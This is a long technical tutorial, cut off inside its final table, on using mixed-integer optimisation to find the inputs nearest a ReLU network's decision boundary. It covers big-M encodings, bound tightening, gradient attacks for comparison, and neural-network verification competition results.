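# Finding Challenging Inputs Near a Neural Network's Decision Boundary with Mixed-Integer Optimisation

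## What the method does and the ideas behind it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans of handwriting into the ten digits. Many classifiers are neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to them, very often the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and the trained network is a long formula that anyone who has the weights can analyse mathematically.

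The method looks for points where a network is about to change its answer and measures how far they lie from an input whose right answer is known. For networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, mixed-integer optimisation can solve this problem exactly. The search returns an input and, if it runs to the end, a proof that no such input lies closer to the known one. Testers can use the inputs it finds as test cases, and developers can add them to the training data.

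### Scores, boundaries and distances

For each input, the network computes one number per class, called the class score (often "logit" in the literature). The predicted label is the class with the highest score, written as argmax. Suppose a digit classifier gives an image scores of 2.0 for "4", 5.1 for "5", 4.9 for "6", and less for the rest. The predicted label is "5". The score difference is the current class's score minus a rival's, so it is 0.2 against "6" and 3.1 against "4". The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose two highest class scores are equal. The image would lie on it if it were altered until "5" and "6" tied for the highest score. A tie between lower scores does not count, so an input with scores of 3, 3 and 5 is not on the boundary and is assigned to the third class.

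Many networks convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gives an example in which scores of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, and a score difference of 1 always becomes a probability ratio of about 2.72. A search for the boundary can therefore leave out the softmax and work on the scores. This is useful because linear constraints cannot express an exponential.

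A seed is a known, labelled input from which a search starts or around which it is confined. It gives a reference point for measuring distance to the decision boundary. Without a seed, the smallest distance is zero, which is useless, because some inputs lie on the boundary. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when they defined a bound over all inputs of a class, and they avoided it by counting only inputs that the network assigns to the class by a clear margin.

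The field mostly uses three measures of distance. If a seed has three pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a changed version has values (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the pixels differ by 0, 0.3 and 0.4.

- The L1 distance adds up the changes: 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

None of these distances closely matches how similar two images look to people. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged that no distance measures this perfectly, but they used such distances because they were standard in the field.

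The usual target is the minimum distortion, which is the distance from a seed input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The difference between class scores is an unreliable guide to this distance, because changing one pixel by 0.01 may wipe out a difference of 0.2 where the scores are steep, while the same difference may hold over a long stretch of input space where they are flat. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) formulate the search as minimising d(x′, x) over all valid inputs x′, subject to argmax f(x′) ≠ λ(x), where x is the seed, λ(x) its true label and f(x′) the list of class scores. An image is valid if every pixel is between 0 and 1. A tester who cares about one particular error, such as a 5 read as a 6, can require that label instead of accepting any wrong one. *FormuEvo* (2026),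 a paper on using language models to find formulations that solvers finish faster, includes this search among its problems, with L1 distance and a named wrong label.

### Why testers look near boundaries

Testers of ordinary software have long picked test cases at the edges of the allowed range. For a booking form that accepts ages from 18 to 65, boundary-value testing tries 18, 19, a middle value such as 40, 64 and 65. If a programmer typed "greater than 18" instead of "at least 18", the only accepted age that would reveal the mistake is 18, so a dozen ages picked at random from the range would probably miss it. If the form has a second field with its own range, five values for each field give 25 combinations, which still take an afternoon at most to test.

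Testing near a boundary is also useful for classifiers, but the usual procedure does not work for them. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the size of the input space and the lack of a clear partition of it. In a digit classifier, for example, the boundary between 5 and 6 comes from training rather than a specification. It lies in a space with 784 dimensions for a 28-by-28 scan, and the tester has to find it before testing inputs near it. The paper's tool, Mimicry, takes the class with the second-highest probability as its target and uses a generative model to blend images towards that class until the top two probabilities are nearly equal. Mimicry does not use the network's weights, whereas the optimisation approach needs them to compute exact distances.

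Suppose the tester now has an image whose scores for "5" and "6" are nearly equal. It could be a clear 5 that the network labels correctly, a clear 5 that the network mislabels as "6", or a scrawl that two careful readers would label differently and that therefore has no right answer. Someone has to look at the image to tell these cases apart, because the scores can't distinguish them. Weissl and colleagues therefore had human assessors decide whether their generated images were still valid and still showed the original class. The distinction also affects what happens next. The correctly labelled 5 shows that the network's margin is thin, while the mislabelled 5 is a counterexample that reveals an error somebody should fix. If the scrawl goes into a training set with a confident label, the network is trained to treat a guess as the right answer.

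### What a mixed-integer programme is

"Programme" here has the old sense of a plan. A mixed-integer programme consists of variables to choose, some of which must be whole numbers, constraints that the variables must satisfy, and an objective to minimise or maximise. If the objective and all the constraints are linear, it is a mixed-integer linear programme. In their tutorial *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that the linear kind is generally much easier for current solvers than the others. L1 and L-infinity distances keep the search linear, while L2 makes the objective quadratic.

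Without the whole-number rule, the problem is a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) points out that problems with the rule are NP-hard even when every whole-number variable can only be 0 or 1, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with size. Gradient methods do not help either, because a variable that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow.

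Solvers avoid much of this by solving an easier problem, called the relaxation, which allows fractions where the original requires whole numbers. Its answer bounds the true one. For example, suppose a workshop has 7 hours and each table takes 2 hours to make. If fractions of a table are allowed, the most it can make is 3.5. No plan for whole tables can exceed that, so 4 is impossible and a plan that makes 3 is the best there is.

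A ReLU network can be written as a mixed-integer programme because each ReLU behaves like a switch. It passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 records which. Once every switch is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and finding the nearest suitable input under L1 or L-infinity distance is a linear programme. The difficulty is that there are so many possible settings. Even a tiny network with 24 ReLUs has up to 2^24 of them, about 16.8 million.

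The solver fixes a few switches, solves the relaxation for the rest, and discards a whole family of settings when its bound is already worse than the best input found so far. This avoids trying every setting one by one. Partway through a minimum-distortion search, the solver may have found a counterexample at L1 distance 0.9 and proved that none lies closer than 0.7. The difference between these two distances is the optimality gap, and when it reaches zero, the answer is exact. If the tester stops earlier, the nearest counterexample is still known to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, which may be useful in itself. How fast the gap closes depends heavily on how closely the relaxation matches the real problem. Justin and colleagues say this is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of variables or constraints.

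### Gradient-based attacks

The more common way to find such inputs is to follow the slope of the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. During training, software computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation gives its change with each pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the slope once and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). They explain that such a crude step works because small changes add up. If 784 pixels each move by 0.1, and the weights have an average size of 0.05, a linear score can shift by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 3.9, even though each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with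 ε at 0.25, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took many small signed steps, projecting the input back into the allowed region around the seed whenever a step took it outside. They also restarted from 100,000 random points in that region for each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. FGSM and PGD both need the allowed distance in advance and push the loss as high as they can within it, so they often end up well past the boundary.

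The attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW) is closer to the search for a nearest input. It minimises the size of the change plus c times a penalty. The penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the wanted wrong class t, so it reaches zero exactly when t draws level. A floor of −κ on the penalty lets the user ask for a margin. With κ = 0, going beyond the boundary does not reduce the penalty further, while with a larger κ the attack looks for an input that the network assigns to t more firmly. The constant c sets how heavily the penalty counts against distance. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST runs, a value below 0.1 rarely produced a wrong label, while a value above 1 always did but at a needlessly large distance. They therefore searched for the smallest c that worked, in 20 rounds of bisection with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. Random restarts reduce the risk of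 settling in a poor local minimum but do not remove it, and no gradient-based attack can prove that no closer misclassified input exists.

### Where the method came from

Several groups arrived at the encoding within months of each other in 2017, for different reasons. In May, Cheng and colleagues used it to compute how much disturbance a classifier tolerates before another class can overtake the right one. In June, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used it in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* to check whether a network can ever produce a given bad output. They tested a small controller that balances a pole on a cart, looking for states where the pole leans right but the controller does not favour a push to the right by a wide margin. The solver found no such state anywhere in the range of positions, speeds and angles they specified, which simulation could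 not have established. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied a similar formulation to count the linear pieces that make up a network's function. In November, Tjeng and colleagues made the approach much faster. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) reached the same goal by a different method in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used a logic-based solver to check repeatedly whether a counterexample existed within a given distance, and narrowed the range until it was under 0.001.

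Fischetti and Jo (2017) took the most important step for this method in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, where they used a model of a trained network to build inputs. They did not claim the model as new and credited the region-counting work with a similar one. They fixed the weights and let the solver choose the pixel values. The network had three hidden layers of eight ReLUs and classified 93.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. For each seed, they required a particular wrong answer, the true digit plus five (so a 0 had to be classified as a 5 and a 6 as a 1), and minimised the L1 distance from the seed. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.2, the solver had to change more pixels.

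They also required the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% above every other, so their images lie past the boundary by a margin they chose. If the 20% is lowered to zero, the same programme searches for the nearest point at which the wrong digit's score equals the highest of the others. They considered the ability to add or change a condition in one line a key advantage over earlier attacks. The networks were very small, though, and computing times reached an hour or more as soon as they tried somewhat bigger ones.

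### The working order

In practice a search runs through seven steps.

1. Choose the seeds. They should be labelled inputs that the network gets right, because for a seed it already gets wrong the minimum distortion is zero.
2. Encode the network, with its weights as constants and its inputs and units as variables. Much of this work carries over from seed to seed: Fischetti and Jo computed limits on each unit's values once and saved them in a file.
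3. Set the objective and the conditions, for example the least L1 distance at which "6" scores at least as high as "5", with every pixel between 0 and 1.
4. Solve, usually under a time limit, and keep the proved bound along with the input.
5. Check the result by running it through the original network. Solvers work to a tolerance (Lomuscio and Maganti allowed a total error of one part in a million in most of their tests), and an image file stores only 256 levels per pixel. At a near-tie, either can tip the label back.
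6. Label the input. A person can do it, or the tester can copy the seed's label, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they trained on altered images. Copying is safe only while the change is too small to turn one digit into another. Truly ambiguous images should go into a pile of their own.
7. Use what is left, as a test that future versions of the network must pass or as extra training data. Cheng and colleagues had already proposed the second use in 2017, suggesting that minimally perturbed inputs might improve a classifier if they went into its training set.

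## Encoding a trained network and solving the search

### One binary variable per ReLU

A trained network's weights are constants, so a linear equation gives the input z of each ReLU in terms of the previous layer's outputs. Only the step from z to the output y = max(z, 0) may need an integer variable, depending on the range of z. Suppose z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u throughout the region searched. If u is zero or less, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and y = z. In both cases the unit is called stable and needs only a linear equation.

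When l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The encoding then adds a binary variable a, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and four inequalities. In the form that Tjeng and colleagues use, they are:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so the solver cannot switch a unit off while its input is positive. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z never falls below l. With a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which already holds. If z = 0, either value of a is allowed and gives y = 0.

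Modellers call this a big-M formulation, after the large constant M that often replaces −l and u. Fischetti and Jo wrote the same switch as z = y − s, where y and s are non-negative, plus two if-then rules that force one of them to zero. Modern solvers accept such rules directly and can turn them into inequalities like the ones above. This is convenient, but the solver must then compute l and u, and Fischetti and Jo found that its bounds can be rather inaccurate.

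Repeating this for every unit gives an exact model of the whole network. Once the input is fixed, the constraints allow only one value for each y, which is the value the network would compute.

### Pooling, distances and the activations that do not fit

Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of several values v₁, …, vₙ. Its encoding has one binary variable aᵢ per value, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The output y must satisfy y ≥ vᵢ and y ≤ vᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every i, where lᵢ is the lower bound of vᵢ and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other values. When aᵢ = 1, the second constraint becomes y ≤ vᵢ, so y = vᵢ. When aᵢ = 0, its right-hand side is at least Uᵢ, so it has no effect.

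The encoding can drop some candidates for the maximum before the search starts. If three values have the ranges 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and −1 to 0.5, the third can never be the largest, because the second is always at least 1. The same encoding handles the condition that the network may choose any wrong class, which compares the current class's score with the maximum of the others. It can also drop every class whose score cannot get high enough. Convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks and batch normalisation after training are linear, so they need no binary variables.

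The distances can be encoded without binary variables. For L1, the model adds a variable δⱼ for each pixel, with δⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and δⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ, and minimises the sum of the δⱼ. At the minimum, each δⱼ equals the absolute change in its pixel. For L-infinity, a single variable ε replaces all the δⱼ in these constraints, and the solver minimises ε. For L2, the solver minimises the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)², with no extra variables.

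Solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so the model constrains the score difference to be zero or less instead of less than zero. This suits a search for the boundary, because the nearest input that meets the constraint must lie exactly at a tie. If its score difference were negative, a small step back towards the seed would keep it negative and shorten the distance.

Sigmoid and tanh do not fit this encoding because they are curves with no straight pieces. Transformer attention layers do not fit either, because they multiply variables together and apply a softmax in the middle of the network, where it cannot be left out. A user can approximate a curve with short straight segments, but the proof then holds only for the altered network unless the user also bounds the approximation error.

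### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a classifier with one input x between −3 and 3, two classes and two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(x + 3, 0)
- h₂ = max(−x − 0.5, 0)
- score difference m = 2.5 − 0.5·h₁ − 3·h₂

The seed is x = 0, where h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so m = 1 and the current class wins. The task is to find the nearest x at which m falls to zero.

The input to h₁ ranges from 0 to 6, so h₁ is stable and equals x + 3 throughout. The input to h₂ ranges from −3.5 to 2.5, so h₂ is unstable and needs a binary variable a, which leaves two cases, one for each value of a.

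With a = 0, h₂ is zero and x must be at least −0.5. The score difference is 2.5 − 0.5(x + 3) = 1 − 0.5x, which reaches zero at x = 2, a distance of 2 from the seed.

When a = 1, h₂ = −x − 0.5 and x must be at most −0.5. The score difference is 1 − 0.5x − 3(−x − 0.5) = 2.5 + 2.5x, which reaches zero at x = −1, a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is therefore x = −1. Substituting it into the network gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0.5 and m = 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.

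A solver starts from the relaxation, in which a may be a fraction. Combining the two inequalities that contain a gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where the right-hand side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u. For h₂ this bound is h₂ ≤ 2.5(3 − x)/6. At the seed, x = 0, the bound allows h₂ to be anything from 0 to 1.25, though the true value is 0. A tie there needs only h₂ = 1/3, so the seed itself counts as a boundary point in the relaxation. The relaxation therefore gives a distance of 0, which is a correct but useless bound.

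The solver then branches, solving one linear programme with a = 0 and another with a = 1. These give distances of 2 and 1, so it stops with x = −1 after three linear programmes in all. Suppose instead that the network had twenty more unstable units and the solver had already found the point at distance 1. If the relaxation with a = 0 still gave a bound of 2, the solver could discard all 2²⁰ settings of the other units in that branch at once. The method is called branch and bound after these two steps.

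If the search is restricted to x between −0.9 and 0.9, the input to h₂ ranges only from −1.4 to 0.4, and the line drops to h₂ ≤ 0.4(0.9 − x)/1.8 = 0.2 − 0.222x. Under the relaxation, the score difference is at least 1 − 0.5x − 3(0.2 − 0.222x) = 0.4 + 0.167x, which is never below 0.25 in this range. No value of x gives a tie, even with fractions allowed, so the relaxation is infeasible, and solving this one linear programme proves that no boundary lies within 0.9 of the seed.

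### Tightening the bounds

The fastest way to find l and u for each unit is interval arithmetic, which takes hardly longer than running the network. It takes the range of every value in the previous layer and assumes the worst combination. For an upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of the matching range and each negative weight by the bottom. This ignores that all the values come from the same input. In the example, with x between −0.9 and 0.9, h₁ lies between 2.1 and 3.9 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so interval arithmetic gives m ≥ 2.5 − 1.95 − 1.2 = −0.65. This bound combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = −0.9. A linear programme that minimises m under the relaxed constraints has to use the same x for both, and it returns 0.25. In a deep network, interval bounds get looser with each layer.

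Linear programmes take more computation than interval arithmetic, because each unit may need two of them. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programmes only for units whose input sign is still undetermined. Once the sign is settled, the unit is stable and tighter bounds don't help. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic is already exact when each pixel varies independently, so no linear programme is needed.

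Each bound can also be computed by solving a small mixed-integer programme that keeps the binary variables. Fischetti and Jo did this layer by layer, with a limit of five minutes per bound. On a network with 70 hidden units, the solver proved which counterexample was nearest for 7% of the seeds within 300 seconds when it used its own bounds, and for 67% when it used theirs. The average optimality gap fell from 71.8% to 11.4%. Tjeng and colleagues point out that stopping a bound computation early doesn't affect correctness, because the solver's best proven limit at that point is still a valid, though looser, bound.

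Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributes by removing one at a time. They tested whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could make an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs mislabel each test image. The full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. When they skipped interval arithmetic and went straight to linear programmes, it took 7.77 seconds.

In another test, they computed the bounds over all valid images and only then restricted the search to the neighbourhood of the seed. The average time rose to 57.96 seconds, excluding about an hour spent beforehand computing bounds that all the images could share. The small example shows why. If the bounds for h₂ come from the full range of −3 to 3, the relaxation still allows h₂ = 1/3 at x = 0, so it proves nothing about the range from −0.9 to 0.9 and the solver has to branch.

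The largest slowdown came from replacing l and u with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, as several earlier encodings had done. The average time rose to 4,598 seconds per image. In the example, over the range −0.9 to 0.9, M would be 1.4 and the relaxation would allow h₂ to reach 0.45 at the seed, which is enough for a tie, so the one-step proof would no longer work. Loose constants also weaken the linear programmes that compute bounds for later layers, which may explain why 4,465 of the 4,598 seconds were spent computing bounds.

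### Unstable units matter more than size

Tjeng and colleagues reported the following averages for four MNIST networks, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to keep a provable error bound low | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
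| Large convolutional, trained to keep a provable error bound low | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same layout, but one took almost forty times as long as the other. The smallest of the four networks was the slowest. More than half of its units were unstable, and the bounds never ruled out any of the nine wrong digits, whereas in the large convolutional network they ruled out almost seven on average. The number of unstable units depends on the region as well as on the network, so widening the search around a seed makes the problem harder.

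Their largest network, a residual network for the CIFAR-10 collection of small colour photographs, had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were unstable. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, but the network mislabelled 73% of the unaltered test images, and those needed no search.

Both training and pruning can make a network easier to search. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero in the slow 500-unit network, the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs then apply only to the pruned network, so that is the one that has to be deployed.

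### Stronger relaxations

Even with exact bounds l and u, the big-M relaxation can be loose because it uses only a unit's total input z, not the separate values that make it up. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show this in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* with a unit y = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0) whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. Here l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the unit is off and y should be 0, but the big-M relaxation allows y = 0.25 with a = 0.5.

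Adding the inequality y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a removes this point. The inequality is valid because x₁ is at most 1. If the unit is on, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 cannot exceed x₂ − 0.5, and if the unit is off, the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ x₂. At x₂ = 0 it forces both a and y to be 0. Anderson and colleagues derive one such inequality for every subset of a unit's inputs and prove that the full set gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU over a box of inputs. In the worked example each hidden unit has only one input, so these inequalities would add nothing.

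A unit with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of inputs, too many to write down an inequality for each. The solver can start from the big-M constraints, solve the relaxation, and then add the inequality that the current solution violates most. Finding that inequality takes only one pass over the inputs, because the solver can decide separately whether each input belongs in the subset.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers of four filters each. The commercial solver Gurobi, running on one processor thread, averaged 174 seconds per question with the new inequalities and 1,233 seconds with the big-M constraints and its standard ones. With the standard set-up, it failed to finish 79 questions within half an hour. On a larger network, they compared only the bounds before any branching. The new inequalities improved the bound by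 15% in 8 seconds, while Gurobi's own methods improved it by 18% in 613 seconds.

The larger network had nearly the same layout as the small convolutional networks that Tjeng and colleagues searched in seconds or minutes, and the changes allowed to each pixel were smaller, at about 0.04. Yet Anderson and colleagues did not try to solve these problems to completion. They had not trained the network to be easy to verify, and most testers who receive a finished network also get one that was not trained this way.

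The alternative to adding inequalities one by one is to add variables. Giving every unit its own copy of all its inputs also produces the tightest relaxation, but makes the model so large that Gurobi could not solve even the first linear programme for the larger network in half an hour. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) compromise by dividing each unit's inputs into N groups and adding one variable for each group's share of the weighted sum. The relaxation is the same as big-M with one group, tightens whenever a group is split, and is the tightest possible with one group per input.

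Which weights are grouped together matters as well as the number of groups. If a unit has the weights 1, 1, 100 and 100, putting a small weight with a large one leaves the input with the small weight almost unconstrained, because its term barely affects the bound of about 101 on the group's sum. Tsay and colleagues therefore group weights of similar size. In their experiments, which included the search for the nearest counterexample in L1 distance, their formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M within an hour and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems solved.

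### Running the solver

A solver works more efficiently if it starts from a counterexample, which a gradient-based attack can usually find in seconds. Fischetti and Jo note that a complete starting solution is unusually easy to build for a network model, because the user can run the network on the attacked image and record the value of every unit. In many other big-M models, it is hard to find any solution that satisfies all the constraints. Fischetti and Jo suggest finding starting solutions by gradient descent and letting the solver improve them.

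The attack's result also limits the region to search. Suppose an attack on the worked example returns x = −1.2. The nearest boundary point cannot be more than 1.2 from the seed, so the user can restrict x to the range from −1.2 to 1.2 and recompute all the bounds there. A search for the nearest input then gets most of the benefit that Tjeng and colleagues got from a fixed region. If no attack succeeds, the user can start with a small radius instead. If the solver proves that it contains no boundary point, that radius is a lower bound on the minimum distortion, and the user can try a larger one.

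If a search reaches its time limit with a bound but no counterexample, it has still proved that every input closer than the bound keeps its label. When some searches over a test set don't finish, the error rate is known only as a range. For the network trained on PGD examples in the table above, Tjeng and colleagues found that between 4.21% and 7.21% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so. The range is 3 percentage points wide because the solver had not settled 3% of the images after 20 minutes on each.

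Solver logs usually give the optimality gap as a percentage of the best solution, so a counterexample at distance 0.9 with a bound of 0.7 appears as a gap of about 22%. In a minimum-distance search, a gap of 100% means the bound is still zero and the solver has proved nothing yet, however good its counterexample is. More time alone may not help, and shrinking the region or tighter bounds on the units usually work better. If the log shows a bound but no solution, the remedy is to run another attack to look for a counterexample.

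The choice of solver affects both the speed of the search and the precision of the result. On the 4,804-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues measured 3.52 seconds per image with Gurobi, compared with 18.92 for Cbc and 35.78 for GLPK, which are both free and open-source. Gurobi settled every image and gave an exact error of 4.38%. Cbc bounded it between 4.30% and 4.82%, and GLPK between 3.50% and 7.30%. These are old versions of all three programs, so the ranking may have changed, but the test shows that it is possible to get useful bounds without a commercial licence.

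### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample within distance r of a given seed is NP-complete for the L1 and L-infinity distances. This is because a proposed counterexample is easy to check, and other problems known to be hard can be expressed as instances of this one.

A claim that a counterexample exists is easy to check if the claimant states which ReLUs are on and which are off, because fixing these leaves only a linear programme to solve.

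Hardness can be shown using 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" all at once. The network has one input between 0 and 1 per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The seed has every input at 0.5, and the allowed region is everything within L-infinity distance 0.5 of it. The clause "A or not-B or C" is encoded as the unit max(1 − A − (1 − B) − C, 0), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also has two units, which for A are max(A, 0) and max(2A − 1, 0). The first minus the second equals the smaller of A and 1 − A, which is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1.

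Let the score difference be the sum of all these terms. It is positive at the seed and never negative in the region. It reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A program that could quickly decide whether a tie exists within 0.5 of the seed would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that in every case.

This means that, in the worst case, every extra unstable unit may double the work for all known exact methods. A computer a thousand times as fast could then handle only about ten more units in the same time. Many searches are far from the worst case, so the result can't be used to predict how long a particular search will take. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in much this way, with up to 100 variables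 and up to five clauses per variable. With about 100 seconds per network, four programs solved all 100, and another solved only 31.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The competition is the best public record of what is now possible. Its organisers run every entry on rented machines of equal cost and penalise a wrong answer fifteen times as heavily as they reward a right one. It is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, while the 2026 edition had 13 programs and 24 sets. In most problems, the program must either prove that every input in a given region has the required output or give a counterexample.

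The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that runs mainly on a graphics processor (GPU). It uses branch and bound, but for most networks it computes bounds without solving a linear programme at each step. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then works backwards through the layers to get a single linear expression that bounds the score difference from below. The minimum of a linear expression over a box can be calculated directly. In the worked example, substituting h₂ ≤ 0.2 − 0.222x gave m ≥ 0.4 + 0.167x, and finding the minimum of this bound, 0.25 at x = −0.9, needed no solver.

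The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient steps to raise the bound. The β refers to multipliers that account for the on-or-off decisions made while branching. A GPU can carry out these operations for many branches at once. The program still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with bounds that the faster method has already tightened.

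α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This figure makes the field look somewhat stronger than it is, because many questions were easy. A deliberately minimal entry, which runs one attack and then tries to bound the scores without any branching, settled 1,551. The harder sets give a better idea of the limits.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Average time limit |
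|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 20 min |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 100 s |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 100 s |
| Fully connected, seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 30 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 100 s |

The VGG16 result needs careful interpretation because its questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a narrow region leaves few units unstable even in a very large network. The fully connected networks have only 1,750 ReLUs, but 28 of their questions remained open after the short time limit. The transformers are tiny by current standards, but they were the hardest set in the table. One other program, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the set contains almost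 no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

One set in the 2026 competition directly tests the effect of unstable units. It mixes original networks with versions that a tool called ReluSplitter has rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more unstable units. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions, and Bright, a newer GPU verifier from the University of Kent, settled 82.

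Verifiers can also fail to settle questions about networks trained to be provable. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with recent methods of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. After 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN had not settled 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for one network. Kaulen then chose 60 questions for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and the runner-up 33.

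Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and it too includes mixed-integer programming among its methods. A strong verifier evidently no longer takes years to write. However, a "proof" from any of these programs can be wrong if the program's code contains errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

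A competition question fixes the region in advance, but the search for the nearest boundary point has to find the right radius, which a verifier can do by bisection. If the minimum distortion is known to be below 0.1 and no question runs out of time, seven questions narrow it to an interval of less than 0.001. At up to 100 seconds each, they take at most 12 minutes. For a network with a few thousand ReLUs and a hundred or so unstable ones, an ordinary mixed-integer solver is simpler to set up and accepts any extra linear condition the tester adds. With many hundreds of unstable units, a GPU verifier is better, though some seeds will probably still end with an interval instead of an exact distance.

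## Choosing what to search for

The encoding describes the network, but the user must also give the solver an objective. Four objectives cover most uses. In the table, x is the seed, x′ is the input the solver chooses, d is the distance between them, and m(x′, k) is the score difference at x′ between the seed's class and a rival class k. The last column applies each objective to the one-input example network, where the seed is x = 0 and the two classes tie at x = −1 and x = 2.

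| Search for | Minimise | Subject to | Answer on the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input with a different answer | d(x′, x) | m(x′, k) ≤ 0 for at least one rival k | x = −1 |
| Largest violation within radius r | m(x′, k) | d(x′, x) ≤ r | x = −1.5, where m = −1.25 (for r = 1.5) |
| Nearest tie between two chosen classes | d(x′, x) | m(x′, k) = 0 and no third class scores higher | x = −1 |
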